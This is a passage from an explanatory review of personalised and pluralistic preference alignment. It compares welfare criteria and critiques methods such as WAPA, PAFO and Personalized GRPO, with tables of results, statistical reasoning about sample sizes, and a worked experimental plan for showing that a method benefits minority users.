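| Always B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Each answer a third of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Proportional | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

If second choices are worth 0.5, always giving B is best by both the average and max-min criteria. RLHF without a KL penalty would also choose B, because it ranks answers by Borda count, while NLHF would choose A, the majority's favourite. A minority can do better with a compromise than with its share of the answers. Here, the proportional policy serves the smallest group worse than B does because it gives that group its last choice more than half of the time.

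If second choices are worth only 0.1, no good compromise exists. The average criterion now favours A, which leaves 40 per cent of people with nothing. Max-min gives each answer a third of the time, so 10 per cent of the population has as much influence as 60 per cent, and average utility falls from 0.60 to 0.37. The proportional policy lies between them on both measures, and is the same in both cases because it uses only people's rankings. That helps when nobody can measure how much second choices are worth, but it also means the policy misses a compromise most people would like. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition ignores lower-ranked preferences and hope to include them in future.

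Any max-min policy also has the highest weighted average under some set of weights. In the second case, those weights would count each person who likes C best about 5.5 times as much as each person who likes A best. Collecting more comparisons can't settle whether that ratio is justified. A supporter of the average will question it, and a supporter of max-min can answer that equal weights leave four people in ten with nothing and that the ratio reflects how hard the small group is to satisfy.

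### Between the mean and the minimum

A developer can also choose a point between these two criteria. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, do this for the collection of training data. A language model predicts the preferences of many described people, and the developer can afford to replace 20 per cent of its predictions with true labels. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), chooses which labels to buy so as to maximise

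sum over people of weight × (U + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

U measures the accuracy of a person's training labels from 0 to 1. With ρ = 1 and equal weights, the method maximises the mean of U. As ρ falls, it increasingly prioritises people with less accurate labels, and when ρ is sufficiently negative it reaches max-min, which maximises the lowest U. With ρ = −5, improving the labels of someone at 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.87. A separate weight can favour a chosen group.

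In the experiments, the chosen group is a random tenth of the simulated people. These are the results for label accuracy in one of the datasets, as percentages:

| Labels | Mean | Lowest tenth | Chosen group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal weights, ρ = 1 | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight on the chosen group, ρ = −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

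Here, favouring a chosen group conflicted with favouring the worst off. With ρ = 1, doubling the chosen group's weight raised its score by 9 to 10 points across four datasets but lowered the mean and the score of the lowest-scoring tenth of users. The group received over a third of the true labels, enough to cover about two thirds of its comparisons. Lowering ρ to −5 moved some labels back to people outside the group whose preferences were predicted badly. With equal weights, the same change in ρ raised the lowest tenth's score by at most 0.3 points.

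The choice of welfare function mattered much less after training. Ding and colleagues trained policies under four settings on two of the datasets and measured how well the policies predicted preferences for people in the training data. The mean, lowest-tenth and chosen-group scores each varied by at most 0.13 points between settings, while WAPA's lead over random selection was at least 0.37 points. A random tenth of people has no distinctive tastes, so its members can benefit from labels collected from others. The weights might matter more for a minority whose preferences differ from everyone else's, because the policy would learn little about that minority from other people's labels.

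## What it takes to show that a method benefits a minority

A group's score can rise after training for many reasons, and only some of them mean that the method has learned what the group wants. The claim that a method benefits users with minority preferences needs six premises:

1. The data contain a group of users whose preferences really differ from most people's.
2. A fair baseline serves this group badly.
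3. The method serves the group better than the baseline does.
4. The gain comes from learning the group's preferences, not from answers that everyone would like more.
5. The researchers report the costs to other users and to safety.
6. The result holds for people outside the experiment.

### Objections and controls

An apparent minority may not be real. Its members may be careless raters, or the researcher's cut-off may have created it, since every population has a lowest 15 per cent. An experimenter can check by measuring dissent twice, on separate sets of comparisons. People who looked unusual by chance will mostly move back towards the average the second time, while real dissenters will stay where they were.

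The baseline may also be too weak. A new method often trains for longer or on more data than the model it beats, so the comparison should include a non-personalised model with equal data and computation. It should also include a reweighted baseline, which keeps the ordinary training loss but counts the minority's comparisons more heavily. If the minority supplies 15 per cent of the data, a weight of 85/15, or about 5.7, gives the two groups equal influence. A separate model for each user shows how much can be learned from that user's data alone. With constructed users, an oracle that knows the true preferences shows how much improvement is possible.

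A higher score may reflect the judge's preferences more than the users', so the experimenter needs a judge independent of the data's source, ideally the users themselves.

Even a real improvement may have nothing to do with minority preferences. In PRISM-X, people liked longer and more flattering answers whoever they were. Shuffling user identities, as in the test for consensus collapse, controls for this. If minority users like answers written for majority users as much as answers written for them, the method hasn't learned how their preferences differ.

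A method can also benefit the minority by making another group worse off, which the experimenter can detect only by reporting every group's score before and after. Safety tests should also cover the non-personalised model, since any fine-tuning on conflicting comparisons seems to cause the "personalisation tax".

Finally, the method may work only for the people who supplied its training data, or only for simulated people. Testing it on new, real people checks for both problems, provided some of them have preferences that were absent from training.

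### PAFO

PAFO, by Zhao and colleagues, aims for a Pareto improvement, with no group made worse off. The researchers first train a personalised reward model on everyone's comparisons, then continue training a copy on the minority's comparisons alone. Starting from that copy, they train the final model on everyone's comparisons and on the reward gap that the relevant group's model assigns to each one. Group labels are required only during training. Afterwards, the model takes a user's identifier and a few of that user's past choices.

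Both datasets use constructed users. In PersonalLLM, the minority is the 15 dissenting users. In DSP, which has five answer styles, 60 per cent of users prefer academic answers and 25 per cent prefer business ones. The minority is the remaining 15 per cent, who prefer entertaining, literary or plain answers. Every DSP comparison sets the user's preferred style against one of the other four, chosen at random.

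These are the percentages of choices that each model predicted correctly:

| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| Shared personalised model | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with a penalty on differences between users | 71.3 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 |
| The same, with the minority reweighted | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
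| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

DSP includes a minority by design, and the ordinary model clearly fails it, getting only 31.5 per cent of the minority's comparisons right. That is not far from the score of about 25 per cent that a model would get if it had learned the majority's ranking perfectly and put academic answers first and business answers second.

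DSP also provides good evidence that PAFO's gain comes from information about the user. A model that ignored the user could reach 75 per cent for the minority only by ranking all three minority styles above the other two, and its majority accuracy would then be at most about 18 per cent. PAFO scores 74.5 per cent for the minority and 78.7 for the majority, which is impossible without telling users apart. Overall accuracy would not show this, because a perfect popularity ranking of styles, applied to every user, would score 82.5 per cent, compared with PAFO's 78.1.

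Most of the minority's gain on DSP, however, comes from ordinary personalisation, and the case for PAFO itself is weaker. Reweighting alone produced about two thirds of PAFO's further gain on each dataset, although the majority lost 2 points on DSP. Zhao and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and even 1.3 raises the minority's share of the training signal only from 15 to about 19 per cent, far from equal influence. Among the weights that improved the fairness measures, they chose the one with the highest majority accuracy. A more strongly reweighted model might match PAFO for the minority, or it might harm the majority more, and the experiment doesn't show which.

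Extra training could also explain PAFO's advantage. One variant gives the minority specialist further ordinary training instead of PAFO's imitation step. It reached 73.7 per cent for the PersonalLLM minority, close to PAFO's result, but only 67.4 per cent on DSP. So extra training might explain much of the advantage on PersonalLLM but not on DSP.

PAFO closed 29 per cent of the gap between the shared personalised model and the minority specialist on PersonalLLM, and 37 per cent on DSP, so most of the gap remained. PAFO also outperformed the shared model when the researchers redefined the minority as the lowest 10 or 20 per cent of users, a useful check because the cut-off is arbitrary.

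The evidence only concerns predicting choices between existing answers. Zhao and colleagues trained no policy, ran no safety tests and did not test the method on new users or real people, and they acknowledge the lack of a human audit. A claim of Pareto improvement needs a separate result for each group, but the DSP minority score combines three styles, so one of those groups could have lost accuracy while the other two gained.

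### Personalized GRPO

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, change how a policy learns from rewards. In ordinary group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training reinforces each one according to its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of these answers) / their standard deviation

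Personalized GRPO instead uses the average and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's cluster. An answer then counts as good if its reward is higher than is usual for that cluster.

The researchers define clusters differently in each of their four tasks, and none of the definitions picks out a minority. For predicting the next film a person watches, they form ten clusters from age, gender and occupation. For music reviews, the clusters are seven invented characters with 400 reviews each, so no cluster is smaller than another. For describing the next song a person plays, they form ten clusters from listening histories. For book reviews, the cluster is the number of stars, so a reader who loves one book and hates another belongs to two clusters. A gain on that task shows that the model writes better reviews for a given rating, which is little evidence that it serves different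 readers better.

The main comparison uses the film task and Qwen3-8B, an open model. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served clusters.

| Training | Accuracy | p-value against GRPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | – | 12.5 points |
| GRPO with rewards normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 0.085 | 11.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 0.054 | 23.2 |
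| Personalized GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 0.009 | 11.3 |
| Personalized GRPO, one cluster | 73.0% | – | 10.1 |
| Personalized GRPO, random clusters | 72.0% | – | 18.4 |

Personalized GRPO was more accurate than GRPO, and random cluster labels removed nearly all of that gain. This control, which shuffles identities during training, suggests that meaningful clusters matter. The size of the gain is uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 65.8 per cent against 63.8 for what appears to be the same test. Every model's prompt includes the user's profile, so the experiment tests a way of normalising rewards and has no fully non-personalised baseline.

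The evidence about fairness is much weaker. Wang and colleagues call their method, Personalized GRPO, the most equitable, but normalising within each batch gave a slightly smaller gap, and so did using a single cluster for all users. They say that random labels should reduce the method to one running average for everybody, which is what a single cluster provides, yet the gaps for those two versions differ by 8 points. Either the researchers grouped users differently when they measured the two gaps, or training runs vary by far more than the 1.2 points by which Personalized GRPO narrowed GRPO's gap. In any case, a narrower gap could come from lower accuracy in the best-served cluster, and the paper doesn't report accuracy for any minority.

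The theoretical explanation also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' own definition of a GRPO group. They argue that GRPO favours dominant preferences because it normalises different users' rewards together, but they define a group as answers to the same user and prompt. In their numerical example, three groups' answers succeed 10, 50 and 90 per cent of the time, and GRPO gives them average learning signals of 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6. Putting each group's own average and standard deviation into the new formula gives the same three numbers. Personalized GRPO is more likely to have an advantage when all the answers to a prompt receive the same reward, because GRPO then learns nothing from them, while Personalized GRPO can still compare them with past rewards.

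Two language models compared Personalized GRPO's song descriptions and book reviews with GRPO's. Personalized GRPO won 50 to 56 per cent of comparisons on songs and 67 to 75 per cent on books, depending on the judge and the wording of its instructions. The reference texts came from existing datasets, so the judges were independent of the data's source. The researchers also checked for loss of general knowledge on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, but ran no safety tests. Qwen3-8B's MMLU score changed by at most 0.06 points, and the smaller Gemma-2B's fell by up to 0.6.

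| Premise | PAFO | Personalized GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A minority exists | Yes, by construction | Not shown, because clusters don't measure dissent |
| A fair baseline serves it badly | Yes | Shows only that some clusters score lower |
| The method serves it better | Yes for predicted choices, but only slightly better than weak reweighting | No result for a minority |
| The gain comes from its preferences | Yes on DSP | Random clusters remove the accuracy gain, but this doesn't isolate a minority |
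| Costs are known | Majority accuracy only | General knowledge only |
| The result holds for other people | Not tested | Uses real people's records, but reports no separate test on new users |

### Technical choices that can look like group differences

An experimenter who trains a separate model on each group's ratings may attribute any difference between the models to the groups. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared the size of such differences with the effects of routine technical decisions.

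The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings. The model that wrote the answers had no safety training, so that participants would see some offensive answers. The researchers then fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of the ratings, had GPT-4o-mini score the results, and pooled the effects across models.

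| Comparison | Difference in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | 0.044 lower |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | 0.084 lower |
| DPO instead of GRPO, training on toxicity and emotional awareness together | 0.139 lower |
| Every rating kept instead of unanimous ones only | 0.203 lower |

Each technical choice had a larger effect than the raters' gender. Suppose one laboratory trains on women's ratings and keeps them all, while another trains on men's ratings and takes a majority vote. If the two effects add up, the first model's toxicity score will be 0.119 lower, and about 70 per cent of that difference will come from the vote. A reader who knew only the raters' gender would attribute the whole difference to it.

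Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Models trained with DPO scored 0.055 higher than those trained with GRPO, so the choice of method affected emotional awareness scores about as much as the choice of raters.

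The amount of data also confounds the technical comparisons. For each quality, the study has 5,475 ratings of 1,761 answers. A majority vote leaves at most one label per answer, and raters agreed completely on only about 15 per cent of answers, or roughly 260. Losing data may therefore explain much of the poor result for unanimous ratings. It can't explain all the differences between methods, because averaging the ratings and picking one person's rating both leave one label per answer, yet averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating and picking one worked much less well.

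The group effects are also hard to interpret as preferences. Black and conservative participants were more likely to give high ratings for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This could happen if the groups used the scale differently without wanting different answers, because people who rate most answers highly provide less contrast for training. Ali and colleagues didn't ask members of each group to judge the models trained on their ratings. The study is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the change serves those raters better. An experiment meant to show that should hold the rating scale, the treatment of disagreement, the training method and the amount of data constant across groups.

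### How much data the claim needs

A proportion p measured on n independent comparisons has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of one user's measured accuracy is √(0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.11 with 20 comparisons and a true accuracy of 50 per cent, so the measurement will often be about 11 percentage points too high or too low. At a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is 0.09.

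PAFO's tests use 20 comparisons per user, which is too few to show how unequal the users' true accuracies are. On DSP, the standard deviation of users' accuracies is 13.1 per cent of the average, but chance alone would produce about 12 per cent if every user had the same true accuracy. The averages for each group are much more reliable.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on 50 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50 per cent a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two of their win rates would have a standard error of about 10 points if the errors were independent. The method beat the most skewed baseline by 10 to 15 points, only 1 to 1.5 standard errors for each pair of groups. All three pairs favour the method, which makes the result more convincing, but they share the same prompts. Cutting the standard error of one win rate to 2 points would take 625 prompts.

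More comparisons from the same people reduce the standard error less than the formula for independent comparisons implies. The PersonalLLM minority has 300 test comparisons from only 15 users. If the comparisons were independent, PAFO's 75 per cent accuracy would have a standard error of 2.5 points. But if PAFO's true accuracy varies between users with a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is about 3.9 points when estimating accuracy for a wider population of such users.

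Resampling by user takes this into account. The experimenter draws 15 users at random from the 15, allowing repeats, and calculates the result from all of the drawn users' comparisons. The experimenter repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results. With so few users, this range tends to be a little too narrow. It will be much too narrow if the users are near-copies of two or three reward models, as they probably are here. In that case the experimenter should resample the reward models, though three are too few to learn much about a population by any method.

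Testing two methods on the same comparisons makes better use of the data, because only the comparisons that exactly one method gets right affect the difference. On the PersonalLLM minority, PAFO was right 225 times and the reweighted model 220 times. The most favourable possibility for PAFO is that the two differed on only five comparisons and PAFO got all five right. Even then, if the methods were equally good, one of them would get all five right one time in 16. If they instead differed on 25 comparisons and split them 15 to 10, the result would be ordinary for two equally good methods. The data therefore don't show that PAFO is better than reweighting for this group.

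A related mistake is to test each method against a baseline and then compare the p-values. In the film experiment, Personalized GRPO was significantly better than GRPO and variational preference learning narrowly was not, but the accuracies of Personalized GRPO and variational preference learning differed by only 0.35 points. Showing that one is better than the other requires a direct test between them.

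The experimenter must also define the groups before seeing results. Suppose 100 users all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent under both an old and a new method, and each supplies 20 test comparisons. The 10 users with the lowest scores under the old method will average about 64 per cent. If the experimenter calls these users the minority and tests the new method on fresh comparisons from them, they will average 80 per cent, and the new method will appear to have raised their accuracy by 16 points when it changed nothing. The same selection effect makes the lowest of many group scores too low. Zhao and colleagues avoided it by defining their groups from users' preferences instead of a model's errors.

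Trying several definitions creates a similar risk. If a method has no effect and the experimenter tests ten unrelated groupings at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one significant result is about 40 per cent.

### A worked plan

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a personalised method gives better everyday advice to people who disagree with most others. Before the main experiment, they would test the method on constructed users, because an oracle is available there and a method that fails this test isn't worth trying on people.

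1. **Find the minority.** Recruit 1,500 people and have each make two sets of 40 comparisons on prompts that many others also judge. Write the answers to cover a wide range of preferences. A person belongs to the minority if they agree with the majority of the other raters less than half of the time in both sets. Someone whose true rate of agreement is 60 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of falling below half in one set, but only a 0.5 per cent chance in both. Suppose 150 people qualify. Repeat some questions a few weeks later to measure consistency.

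2. **Set aside an unfamiliar preference.** Before training, group the minority users by their choices and leave one of these groups out of the training data.

3. **Train the systems.** Start from one base model, and give each system the same comparisons, computation and effort in choosing settings. Train the new method, a non-personalised model, and a simple personalised model with the minority reweighted, trying weights up to equal influence. Run each training three times. Fit a separate reward model to each user as well, to see how much 80 comparisons can teach.

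4. **Let the users judge.** Each minority user, and each of 300 randomly chosen majority users, compares the new method's answers with three alternatives on 30 new prompts each. The alternatives are the non-personalised model, the reweighted model, and the new method running with the profile of someone from the other group. Hide the labels, randomise the order and keep the answers similar in length. Analyse the people from the set-aside group separately.

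5. **Test safety and accuracy.** Run 5,000 test prompts through the new method with both minority and majority profiles, and through the non-personalised model. If about 3 per cent of answers are unsafe, the margin of error on a difference between two systems is about 0.7 points.

6. **Repeat with new people.** Freeze the systems, recruit again from a different source, and let the method adapt to each new person's 80 comparisons before that person judges it.

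The number of minority users matters more than the number of judgements. If users' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, 150 users with 30 judgements each give a standard error of 1.4 points. The same 4,500 judgements from 15 users would give a standard error of 3.9 points. With 150 users, the experiment has about a 94 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent in any one comparison, and at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting it in all three. Moving people into the set-aside group lowers these chances somewhat, so the researcher should recruit enough extra participants to replace them.

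The researcher publishes the decision rule before collecting any judgements. The method counts as benefiting the minority if the 95 per cent interval for its win rate among minority users, calculated by resampling users, lies above 50 per cent against each of the three alternatives. The majority's interval against the non-personalised model must also lie above 47 per cent, and the experiment must rule out a rise of more than 1 point in unsafe answers. The results from the new participants must meet the same conditions.

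A failure would also be informative. If minority users prefer the new method to the non-personalised model but like answers written for majority users just as much, the method has improved answers in general. If the method only ties with the reweighted model, the minority may have gained, but the added complexity is unnecessary. If it works for the original participants but not for the set-aside group, it can serve only the kinds of minority preference it was trained on.
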